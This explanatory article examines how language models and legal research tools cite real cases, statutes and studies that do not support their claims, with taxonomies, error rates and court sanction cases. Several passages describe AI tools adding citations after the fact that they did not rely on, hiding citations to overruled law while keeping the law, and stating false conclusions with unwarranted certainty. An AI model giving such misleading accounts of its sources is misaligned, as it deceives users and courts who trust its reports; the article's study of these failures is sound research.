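# Confident but wrong: how language models misapply real citations and overstate their certainty

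## What does it mean to cite a real source and still be confidently wrong?

People now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for legal research, medical questions and scientific reviews, and the answers often come with citations. Sometimes the cited work does not exist, which a reader can discover by looking it up. A *misapplied citation* refers to a real case, statute or study that does not support what the answer draws from it. Looking it up may only reassure the reader, who finds a genuine document on roughly the right subject. The wording around the citation often gives no hint of doubt.

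A United States court filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision of the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, and attributed these words to page 322: "Counsel must take affirmative steps to monitor compliance. The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The citation has the correct parties, court, year, volume and first page, but the quotation appears nowhere in the opinion. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces the example from the work of Damien Charlotin, whose database *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks court decisions about AI-made errors and held 1,455 of them in May 2026.

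In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, Scheindlin (2003) had to decide who should pay to restore employees' emails from backup tapes in a discrimination suit, and page 322 sets out a seven-factor test for shifting that cost. Half of the quotation can be traced to the fifth written opinion in the same lawsuit, S.D.N.Y. (2004), where the judge wrote that lawyers who have told a client to preserve evidence must take "affirmative steps to monitor compliance". The "nondelegable" sentence fits poorly even with that opinion, because the judge also acknowledged, quoting another court, that counsel "need not supervise every step" of document production.

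The better-known failure is citing a source that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made this problem famous, a judge sanctioned two New York lawyers for submitting judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The two failures often occur together. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented authorities and ten fabricated ones.

### Four questions about one citation

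Checking a citation properly means finding out whether the source exists, whether it says what the writer attributes to it, whether it applies to the case at hand, and whether the conclusion is true. The answer can easily be yes to some of these questions and no to others. For example, a hypothetical tenant might ask a chatbot how soon a landlord must return a deposit and be told "within thirty days".

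- Existence: the chatbot cites *Harlow v. Pike*, and no court ever decided a case of that name. The deadline might still be thirty days.
- Content: the chatbot cites a real decision about deposits, but the judge dealt only with the cost of repainting and mentioned no deadline.
- Application: the judge did set a thirty-day deadline, and the chatbot reports it accurately. The legislature has since shortened it to fourteen.
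- Truth: the deadline really is thirty days, and the chatbot cites a real decision about noisy neighbours. The tenant has a true conclusion and a useless source.

A claim can also be false even when a real source supports it and applies to the case at hand. For example, a chatbot might accurately report the result of a small drug trial to a patient just like the trial's participants, when that result was a fluke. This happens more easily in medicine and science than in law, where a binding decision partly determines what the rule is.

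The questions also differ in how hard they are to answer. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out that a database lookup exposes a non-existent case or a mismatched case name, but detecting a wrong page, a false quotation or a misrepresented ruling requires the opinion itself. Courts have begun to insist that lawyers read the opinions they cite. The law firm Steptoe describes *LNU v. Blanche*, in which a panel suspended two immigration lawyers over invented cases and quotations. The judges added that checking that an AI's citations are real and roughly on topic is not enough; a competent attorney "must also read and reason".

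### Fabricated, misread, misapplied

A *fabricated citation* refers to a source that does not exist, while a *misapplied citation* refers to a real source that does not support the claim or conclusion it is cited for. Misapplied citations take two forms. In a *misreading*, the source does not contain what the writer attributes to it, as with *Zubulake*. In an *application error*, the writer describes the source correctly but the conclusion does not follow, perhaps because a later rule replaced the old one or because the facts differ.

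Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of tests on commercial legal research tools, includes an example of a tool misapplying a real case. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law and linked to a real case that describes the test and still stands. But the test comes from an older decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

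| Term | Does the source exist? | Does it contain what the writer attributes to it? | Does the conclusion follow from it? | Is the conclusion true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | No | – | – | Possibly |
| Misreading | Yes | No | – | Possibly |
| Application error | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Misgrounded answer | Yes | Either | No | Yes |

The two forms of misapplication can be hard to tell apart. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI agent writing about the boundary between the Earth's core and mantle. The agent drew on research that attributes the weakening of seismic waves there to temperature, but used the same measurements to argue that the minerals are responsible. This looks like an application error because the measurements are real. But if a reader takes the citation to mean that the original researchers attributed the weakening to the minerals,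 the agent has given that reader a misreading of the source.

People misapplied real citations before language models did. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) collects incorrect citations from published science, including one that cites a paper for a link between body-mass index and cancer that the paper never examines.

All of these definitions depend on the word *support*. A passage supports a claim when it gives sufficient reason for that specific claim; sharing its topic is not enough. Verma argues that this difference is unusually hard to see in law, because lawyers often reason by analogy and two passages can discuss the same doctrine in the same vocabulary while supporting different propositions. For this reason, legal citations often include a *pinpoint*, the exact page or paragraph where the support should be. Not every citation is meant to support a claim, however. Working with three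 legal analysts, Verma separated citations that offer a case as the basis for a legal rule from those that record a lawsuit's history or add background and contrary authority. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes judgment, even for trained readers. When all three analysts labelled the same ten citations from court opinions, they agreed unanimously on nine, and they did so on eight of ten from legal briefs. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that most cases, though not all, are clear.

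### Authors use "misgrounded" and "hallucination" differently

The last row of the table leaves out some misapplied citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, the full study behind the Stanford summary, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) call an answer *misgrounded* if it is correct but its cited source does not support it. In their example, an answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the decision behind the warnings that police give to suspects. The researchers examined sources only for answers they had coded as correct, so a false answer with an equally irrelevant citation was coded only as incorrect. The count of misgrounded answers therefore excludes every misapplied citation that accompanied a false conclusion, which is where most of the harm would be.

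"Grounded" also has several meanings. Computer scientists usually mean that an answer is faithful to the documents the system received, even if those were the wrong documents. If a search returns a ruling from the wrong state and the model reports it accurately, the answer is grounded in that sense, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which studies the medical summaries in Google's search results, counts a statement as grounded if a cited page supports it. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) uses a much weaker standard, the share of cited statutes that exist in a reference collection, so a real statute on an unrelated subject scores as well as the right one. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on open biomedical questions, avoids this ambiguity by checking separately whether a cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim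 beside it.

"Hallucination" is defined even less consistently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a survey of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) starts from the same problem. Magesh and colleagues call an answer a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* likewise uses the word for both fake cases and real cases with misrepresented holdings. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for a confident incorrect response, a definition that only about a third of recent papers on the subject share. By that definition, the *Miranda* answer is not a hallucination, because its statement is true.

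Companies have used the word even more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues accept that claim only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. By that standard, they observe, a tool that answered every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would pass. Readers can therefore learn very little from a low "hallucination rate" until they know which of the four questions the testers asked.

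### Why real sources turn up in wrong answers

Many systems now use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means they search before they write. A search component picks a handful of documents from a collection, by keyword or by similarity of meaning to the question. The language model then receives their text along with the question and uses both to write its answer. Magesh and colleagues liken this to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of an obscure decision, a model working alone may produce a plausible year from what it imperfectly retains of its training, while a retrieval system can find the record and take the year from it.

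Because the documents come from a real collection, fabricated citations become rarer, but the other errors remain possible. When the Stanford team asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, in which a different judge wrote the opinion.

A citation also does not prove that the model used the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model may answer from what it absorbed in training and then add a plausible reference. Khan and Bhuyan demonstrate this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentions neither Ledger nor the film, and asked again. The model gave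 the same answer but cited the television episode, although the Ledger article was still available. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a *correct* citation, whose source supports the statement, from a *faithful* one, on which the model also relied. A reference added afterwards is not misapplied if the passage supports the claim, because misapplication concerns only support.

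### Where a reader can find confidence

A model's confidence appears in three places. The first is a stated number, such as "90% sure", which a user can ask for. The second is the wording of the answer, since "clearly" and "the court held" express more certainty than "probably". The third is the set of probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model builds its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and at each step it computes how likely every possible continuation is. A developer with access to these probabilities can see, for instance, how much fell on "yes" and how much on "no".

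A model's wording, its stated confidence and the probabilities it assigns to words need not agree. The invented tenant's chatbot might write "clearly thirty days" and say it is 85% sure when asked, yet have given "thirty" only slightly more probability than "fourteen". The probabilities are also an imperfect guide to the truth, because one fact can be worded many ways and a low probability may only reflect a choice between synonyms. Most readers see only the prose. In the *Zubulake* filing, the quotation marks and page number convey certainty because they imply that those exact words appear on that page.

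A user who asks a model "how sure are you?" will normally get a figure for the conclusion, which is little evidence of whether the cited page supports it. The *Miranda* answer deserves near-total confidence as a statement of the law in 2025, when the study appeared, even though its citation deserves none.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty of them are right. A model is *overconfident* when its average confidence exceeds its average accuracy. Dahl et al. (2024), in *Hallucinating Law*, describe calibration more loosely, as whether confidence is correlated with correctness. A model can meet this looser definition and still be overconfident if its more confident answers are right more often but its stated confidence is always too high.

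Calibration describes a whole set of answers, so it doesn't show whether any one of them is right. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gives a hundred answers at 95% confidence will get about five wrong. Those five are *high-confidence errors*, wrong answers above a confidence threshold the tester has chosen, and they have the same stated confidence as the correct answers. A model can avoid some of these errors by *abstention*, which means declining to answer or reporting that no source settles the question. To catch the rest, the reader has to check the cited source.

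## In what ways can a real source be misapplied?

In 2026, two research groups classified the errors found when checking cited sources, one using court filings and the other scientific papers. Both classifications cover misreadings well because they compare a sentence with the source text it cites. They mostly miss application errors, which that comparison cannot reveal.

### Five errors in court filings

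*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) derives five types of error from American court cases that discuss false citations. One is the *non-existent citation*, which other papers on the subject call a fabricated citation. For instance, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which matches no real case.

In a *case name mismatch*, the name belongs to one case and the reference number to another. A lawyer suing Colgate-Palmolive cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* in the subscription database Westlaw. This type of error falls between fabrication and misapplication. If the lawyer meant one of the two cases and it supports the claim, a reader can correct the citation with some effort. If neither case supports the claim, the citation is no more useful than an invented one. Liu and colleagues count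 mismatches together with non-existent cases when they measure how often models hallucinate.

The remaining types concern a case that the writer has identified correctly, and all of them are misreadings:

- An *incorrect pinpoint* sends the reader to the wrong page. In an example that the researchers built, page 514 becomes page 511.
- A *verbatim misquote* puts words in quotation marks that the judge did not write. A plaintiff suing the game publisher Take-Two quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, on the power of courts to "police themselves". The quotation does not appear in the decision.
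- A *content misrepresentation* uses the case for a point it does not support. A defence lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania court, in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, had emphasised that plaintiffs must show the "precise defamatory content and origin" of a statement. The opinion does not discuss how a complaint must identify defamatory words.

These misreadings vary widely in how much damage they do. In the *Blackwell* filing, no support remains for the lawyer's argument, but a citation with a wrong page number may still refer to a good source. When the researchers made misquotes for their test, they swapped a word or two for synonyms, so that a dispute which "falls within those carve-outs" instead "resides within those exclusions". The altered quotation means the same thing and still supports a lawyer's argument, although a judge may object to invented words in quotation marks.

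*Who Checks the Citations?* defines content misrepresentation broadly enough to include application errors, but its examples are narrower. A language model created many of them by rewriting a lawyer's statement of a *holding*, the point of law that a court decided. The model's instructions suggested moving the holding to another constitutional provision, substituting a different legal test, widening or narrowing the rule, or assigning it to the wrong stage of a lawsuit. In one example, a sentence about why certain rules could not support a claim for retaliatory dismissal became one about any private policy under Kansas law. All of these changes misstate what the court decided, and none keeps the description accurate while applying the holding to the wrong date, place or facts.

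### Nine errors in scientific papers

*How Are Citations Wrong?* introduces VeriCite, the dataset that the scientific classification belongs to. Each of its 1,453 citations pairs a sentence from a citing paper with a passage from the cited one. To develop the categories, two researchers deliberately distorted correct citations and compared the results. They then refined the categories against earlier classifications and searched published papers for real instances.

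| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric error | A figure changes | A paper reports that 32% of patients dropped out before treatment; its source gives 23% for dropout and early death together | Misreading |
| Opposite | The finding reverses | A paper reports that a protein was absent from the gut of certain mice; the source reports it there, chiefly in the colon | Misreading |
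| Entity error | One thing replaces another | A source on diabetic retinopathy becomes a source on diabetic macular oedema | Misreading |
| Tortured phrase | Nonsense replaces a standard term | "Device getting to know" stands for "machine learning" | Often neither |
| Over-generalization | A specific finding becomes a broad claim | Difficulties with analysing Twitter posts become difficulties with all social media | Either |
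| Over-specific | A general finding becomes too narrow | A survey of focus-group research becomes a recommendation to hold three groups | Misreading |
| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | A study of weight, heart disease and stroke also has to support a claim about cancer | Misreading |
| No evidence | Nothing in the source bears on the claim | A paper on moth pheromones supports a sentence about electronics | Misreading |
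| Other | The error fits no other category | – | Varies |

Most of the published examples come from ordinary human carelessness, but the moth paper could be miscited without anyone misunderstanding it or even opening it. A fault in the system that resolves DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scientific papers, led thousands of unrelated studies to cite it.

The focus-group example shows how similar the two forms of misapplication can be. The cited survey described practice in 220 papers and found that researchers had held anywhere from one focus group to 96, with a median of five. The citing study used three groups and called that number "recommended" by recent studies. The survey team later replied, "In no part of our study did we recommend specific sample sizes." VeriCite files this under over-specific, an awkward fit because the faulty step goes from what researchers do to what they should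 do. It is a misreading because the citing sentence attributes a recommendation to the survey. If the citing study had instead reported the range accurately and concluded that three groups must therefore be enough, the same bad inference would have been an application error.

Over-generalization can also be either a misreading or a misapplication, and VeriCite's label doesn't distinguish between the two. A writer misreads a study of Twitter by claiming that it found a problem on all social media, but misapplies it by reporting the Twitter result accurately and then concluding that all social media has the problem.

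### Errors that depend on the case at hand

A definition in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) explains why both classifications have this gap. The paper treats legal support, which it calls *warrant*, as a relation W(c, a, k) among a claim c, an authority a, and a legal context k, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. An existence check examines only the authority. Comparing a sentence with a passage also examines the claim, which is enough to find a misreading. To find an application error, the checker must also know the context.

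The most familiar part of that context is whether a rule is still in force. A legislature may repeal or amend the rule, or a court with the necessary power may overrule it, but the old text stays in the database. Magesh and colleagues found Lexis+ AI explaining when police may search a car for a driver's identification papers. It took the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, but cited *People v. Lopez*, which overturned *Arturo D.* In another answer, the tool described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. Judges usually have to describe a rule to end it, so their opinion can look like an excellent source for that rule.

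Even the most recent decision may not be binding. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) presents a formal model of precedent in which a decision stops binding later courts if a court with the authority to do so overrules it. A decision also fails to bind if it was *per incuriam*, meaning that the court went against a binding precedent without the authority to do so. If a later decision seems to overrule an earlier one but contradicts another precedent that the later court had to follow, the apparent overruling may have no force. A checker has to trace these relations among decisions, which the text of any single opinion may not reveal.

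A court's location and rank matter because its rulings bind only certain other courts. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a California trial court's order cited as binding law in a housing dispute in British Columbia. Even if the order were well reasoned and the tenants' problems identical, a Canadian court would have no duty to follow it. Rank also matters within a single court. Westlaw's research tool credited the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, with a ruling by a small panel of its judges, although a larger group of the court's judges had since overruled it.

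Confusing the rank of legal sources can also make a tool express too much doubt. Asked about retaliation claims under the federal family leave law, Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively settled the standard for proving causation. Magesh and colleagues point out that a recent decision controlled the question, and that the rulings on the other side were older and came from lower courts. The tool presented settled law as an open question because it gave all its sources equal weight.

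Another common error is to take a party's argument for the court's decision. Judges normally summarise each side's arguments before they decide, so an opinion can clearly state a position that the judge then rejects. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written research reports on Chinese law, describes a report by the research system Qwen_DR that made this mistake. The report cited an appeal judgment for the view that a land-transfer clause in a family property agreement was a gift contract, but one of the parties had argued this and the court had rejected it. Strictly speaking, this is a misreading, because the report attributed the view to the court. Like an application error, it is easy to miss because anyone who searches the judgment for the argument will find it.

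A judge's passing remark can mislead even when it is quoted accurately. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, a precedent binds later courts only on what the court needed to decide. Lawyers call the rest *dicta*. For example, a judge might order a dog owner to pay for a bite and add that a cat owner would probably escape liability. The parties had no reason to argue about cats, and the judge had no need to think the point through. A chatbot makes an application error if it quotes the remark correctly but then tells a cat owner that the law protects them. Taranukhin and Shwartz group dicta with dissents and secondary material, all of which an answer can wrongly present as controlling law.

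The stage of a lawsuit changes what a ruling establishes. An American judge asked to dismiss a case at the outset generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. A ruling that lets the case continue therefore shows only that the allegations would be enough if proved, not that similar evidence would win a trial.

Sometimes a cited rule is real but doesn't cover the question. Another Qwen_DR report claimed that a gift of property in a divorce agreement is exempt from the ordinary rule on revoking gifts, and cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law. That article lets a donor revoke a gift before transferring it, except for notarized gifts and gifts that serve the public interest or a moral obligation. It contains no exception for divorce agreements, and Li and colleagues observe that, read alone, it points towards the opposite conclusion.

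### Patients, causes and the limits of a study

In medicine, whether a finding applies depends mostly on the patient. A clinical trial estimates a treatment's average effect on the people who took part, so an answer can report the trial accurately and still give harmful advice to a patient who differs from them in ways that matter. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by a quarter. It would prevent five heart attacks per hundred patients in a trial where patients start with a 20% risk, but only one per two hundred among patients with a 2% risk. If the drug also causes serious bleeding in one patient in a hundred, it could be a good choice for the first group and a bad one for the second. The proportional reduction may also be different for some patients, such as those whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly.

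A chatbot can also treat a correlation as a cause. Suppose an observational study finds that hospital patients who receive a certain antibiotic die more often than those who don't. If doctors reserve that antibiotic for the sickest patients, the illness could explain the deaths. A randomised trial largely removes this problem because it assigns the drug by chance. A chatbot misreads the observational study if it writes that the study "showed that the antibiotic increases deaths", because the study reported only an association. If it reports the association accurately but then advises patients to refuse the drug, it makes an application error.

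### From source text to false conclusion

Taranukhin and Shwartz provide a legal example short enough to follow in full. Someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, with judgment entered on May 1, 2026, and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The researchers wrote the wrong answer themselves to test their method. It proceeds as follows:

1. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil appeals. This is correct.
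2. The user lost a federal civil case. This is also correct.
3. The 30-day rule therefore governs the user's appeal. This step fails. Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party, and the Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency.
4. The user has 30 days to appeal. This is false.

The real deadline would fall on June 30. A user who read the answer in the second week of June might give up an appeal they still had more than two weeks to file. The same answer and citation would have been right if the opponent had been a private company. The rule supports a statement about ordinary appeals but not the advice to this user, which Taranukhin and Shwartz call partial support.

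The medical example is the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines inhibit DNA repair. It comes from *Missci* (2024), a collection of false health claims that misrepresent real publications. People spread these claims as misinformation, but a model could reproduce the same reasoning.

1. Researchers observed an effect of viral spike proteins, the proteins on the surface of the coronavirus, on the repair of DNA damage. This is an accurate account of the study.
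2. What holds for the viral spike protein also holds for the vaccines. This step fails. The observation concerned viral proteins, and the study's finding cannot simply be transferred to vaccination.
3. COVID-19 vaccines therefore inhibit the repair of DNA damage. The study does not support this.

*Missci* labels the failed step a false equivalence. In practice nobody states this step, which is why the argument can sound sensible. The collection presents each of its 208 claims with an accurate premise from the publication, at least one fallacious premise needed to reach the claim, and the part of the publication that exposes the fallacy (*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, 2024). In another example, a claim that a treatment works in people rests on observations made only in cell cultures.

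The two examples call for different kinds of checking. Reading the whole virus study carefully would show that it concerned viral proteins, but someone who read Rule 4(a)(1)(A) carefully would also need to check the neighbouring provision and know who the opponent was.

### Why existence checks pass these errors

An existence check only checks whether a name, number or title matches a record. *Blackwell v. Eskin*, *People v. Lopez*, Rule 4 and the spike-protein study would all pass. Liu and colleagues note that detecting a misreading requires the opinion itself. Many application errors require information beyond the opinion, because its text cannot show that a later court overruled it. The free case database CourtListener has no information on whether a precedent is still good law.

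Commercial databases flag overruled cases, but these flags can miss an error in the claim a case is cited to support. The case that Lexis+ AI linked to for the abandoned abortion test, described earlier, had not itself been overruled. Filtering out flagged cases can even make matters worse. Magesh and colleagues asked Westlaw's tool about the "equity clean-up" doctrine, which concerns when a court hearing one kind of claim may also decide another. The tool stated the rule with a proper citation, then added an exception without one. The wording of the exception came from a Missouri case that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that point. The researchers suspect that the system writes its text first and then suppresses citations to flagged cases. If so, readers still see the overruled law but lose the citation whose flag would have warned them.

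A misapplied source can still be on the right topic, so checking the topic may not reveal the error. In a passage that correctly quoted *Wesberry v. Sanders* on the power of courts to review congressional districts, Verma replaced the citation with one to *Bartlett v. Strickland*. Both cases concern how electoral districts are drawn, but *Bartlett* interprets a section of the Voting Rights Act and does not contain the quotation. A language model labeled the altered citation as on point.

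### When lawyers can reasonably disagree

A doubtful citation is not always an error, particularly in law. Courts regularly face situations that no earlier decision covers, and lawyers then argue from the most similar one. Suppose a court has held a hotel responsible for a guest's stolen luggage, and a traveller robbed in a rented spare room cites that decision. The traveller's lawyer would stress that both businesses take money to house strangers, and the host's lawyer would reply that a hotel has staff, locks and a front desk. Whether the hotel case supports the traveller depends on which similarities matter, and the court that decided it may not have said.

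Whether a chatbot has misapplied a case can depend on how it words the citation. A chatbot that writes "courts hold hosts responsible for stolen luggage" and cites the hotel case has misread it, but one that writes that the traveller could argue by analogy from the hotel case has used it properly. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept a good-faith argument as warranted, even if it loses, provided that the writer states current law accurately, presents the proposed extension as an argument and discloses authority against it. They label a claim *unsettled* when valid sources conflict or none controls. An answer that presents one side of an unsettled claim as established law is overconfident, even if a court later adopts that side.

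Overruled cases leave some room for disagreement too. Magesh and colleagues counted citations to them as misgrounded, but acknowledge that lawyers might still find such cases a useful place to begin research. Judging a scientific citation can also require inference. VeriCite's annotators accepted a sentence that mentioned "user questions" although the source referred only to training an "intent classifier", a program that identifies what a user wants. They reasoned that such a program must work on users' questions, and marked the example as borderline.

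Li and colleagues had two experts independently label references to Chinese legislation and similar rules. The experts agreed on all 257 judgments about whether a source existed, 88% of 204 about whether it supported the claim, and 80% of 137 about whether the report described it faithfully. Many of the disagreements about support were too small to affect the score, so agreement on the scores themselves rose to 96% for support, but only to 82% for faithful description. In this sample, the experts found it harder to agree on whether a summary was accurate than on whether a rule applied. That may not hold for American or English case law, where lawyers must also judge the force of a precedent and the similarity of its facts.

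## How often are real sources misapplied in law, medicine and research?

Published figures for unsupported citations and claims run from about one in ten to more than nine in ten. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers counted and what total they divided by. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions with ten citations each, and one citation in every answer fails to support its sentence. Then 10% of the citations are misapplied, but 100% of the answers contain a misapplied citation. A researcher who also counts sentences that lack a citation will report a different rate.

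### Legal research tools in spring 2024

For the most careful study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh and colleagues registered 202 legal questions with a public archive in March 2024, before asking any of them, so that they could not later pick questions to suit a result. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI between 22 March and 22 April, and to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without a legal database.

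The largest group, 80 questions, covered general legal research and included practice questions for the bar exam. Another 70 depended on a particular place or time, for example because federal appeals courts disagreed or a precedent had been overturned. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. In one of them, the user wanted a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader, using only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with 85.4% of the original grades.

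Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, meaning that it either made a false statement or made a true one and cited a source that did not support it. Westlaw's tool did so on 33%, and Ask Practical Law AI on slightly more than one in six. GPT-4 did worse than all three. These rates are based on all the questions, including those that a tool declined to answer or answered without citing anything. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles written by the company's own lawyers, gave such incomplete responses 62% of the time. Excluding incomplete responses, the hallucination rate was about a fifth for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI.

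These figures don't measure how often citations are misapplied. An answer counted as hallucinated might contain a false statement with no citation, and an answer with five bad citations counts the same as an answer with one. Longer answers also have more room for mistakes, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, and the errors were independent, answers 1.6 times as long would raise a rate of 17% to about 26%. Length probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between the two products.

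The study's closest measure of application errors is its breakdown of hallucinated answers by cause. One cause is *inapplicable authority*, which means that the tool relied on a document from the wrong jurisdiction or court, on the wrong statute, or on an overruled case. This contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% of those from Westlaw. For each tool, that is between 6% and 8% of all questions, or little more than a dozen answers. The numbers are rough because the researchers had to infer each cause from the list of documents that the tool displayed, and one answer could have several causes.

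Westlaw's tool more often found a relevant document and then misread it. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. It cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, although the Court had held the opposite. It also reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the judge had only described an announcement by the company being sued.

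One of Ask Practical Law AI's errors shows how much a grade can depend on the test date. The tool answered that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allows a ban on gun purchases by people under domestic-violence restraining orders. The article it cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal law against such people possessing guns. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, about two months after the test. After the reversal, the same answer citing the same article would probably have been graded correct but misgrounded.

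Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they do not present their rates as an estimate of how often lawyers encounter errors in everyday use. They were testing the vendors' claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and one clear failure in six is enough to refute it. The products were also changing, and the researchers noticed shifts in Lexis+ AI's responses during the study.

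Newer models still misapply real sources. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a test in which the legal AI company Harvey evaluated AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Hicks gives no rate for this error, so readers cannot tell from this account whether models have improved since 2024.

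*Who Checks the Citations?* reports more recent rates for the easier part of the problem, citations to cases that do not exist or whose name and number do not match. Eight ChatGPT models produced more than 8,000 citations for the same 92 drafting tasks. These errors made up 1.23% of the citations from a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% of those from GPT-5.1. The rates exclude real cases cited for points they do not support, so a model could score 0% and still misapply every case.

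### Errors that reached a judge

Court decisions show the consequences of misapplied citations, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often misapplication occurs. Charlotin's database of decisions about AI errors grew from 121 cases in an early version to 1,455 in May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill, with 1,492 of them from the United States. The increase since May is about five decisions a day, though some of the additions may be older rulings that were found late. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

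Each of Charlotin's entries lists the faulty authorities by type. The entry for *Matter of Matos*, in which a New York court publicly censured the lawyer, lists three misrepresented cases and no fabricated ones. The entry for *LaRoche*, a Vermont case, lists a single false quotation. Entries like these, without fabricated cases, are in the minority. In a review of incidents up to mid-December 2025, the website Social Science Space ranked fabricated citations first, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

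This ranking may reflect how people catch errors more than how often the errors occur. Invented cases are easier to expose, while nobody may bother to read a real case if it sounds familiar and the argument sounds plausible. Court filings could therefore contain more misapplied citations than fabricated ones, and the database would not show it.

Two rulings from 2026 show both kinds of error in the same briefs. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, Bush (2026) explained why the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, was punishing two lawyers. The judges had found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. Some of the cited cases did not exist. Others were real but did not contain the quoted words, or did not discuss the point at all. The judges left out anything that might have been a typing error or sloppy drafting, and wrote that the total would have been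 far higher if they had included arguable errors.

One brief in that case cited *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision, for the rule that the First Amendment does not protect deliberate falsehoods about facts. As LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports, the leading opinion in *Alvarez* rejected the idea that false speech as a category lacks protection.

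The other ruling, Will (2026), *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, an order of 1 July from Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes a misapplied citation that survived a correction. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief on 22 January, and five days later the other side pointed out invented citations and quotations in it. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied the next day that they had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations, and they filed a corrected version. In that version, they had removed the quotation marks from several false statements of law but kept the statements.

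The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* to support the idea that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in another's interest, almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. Will found no such idea in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. The lawyers had assured the court that their authorities "are real" and supported the arguments. Will ordered the lawyer who signed the brief and the law firm to explain why the court should not sanction them, and why the corrected brief dropped the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions.

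Filings like these are not enough to calculate a rate per use. That would also require the total number of briefs that lawyers and litigants write with AI, including those with no errors and those whose errors nobody noticed. Charlotin states that the database does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

Filings also do not always show that AI was involved. The Sixth Circuit asked the two lawyers in *Whiting* whether they had used it, and they answered that the court's order was void. In some of Charlotin's entries the use of AI is only "implied", and Social Science Space notes that in most incidents the particular model is not identified. It is not always clear whether a person or the AI tool introduced an error. In the Delaware case, the tool revised a text that someone had already drafted.

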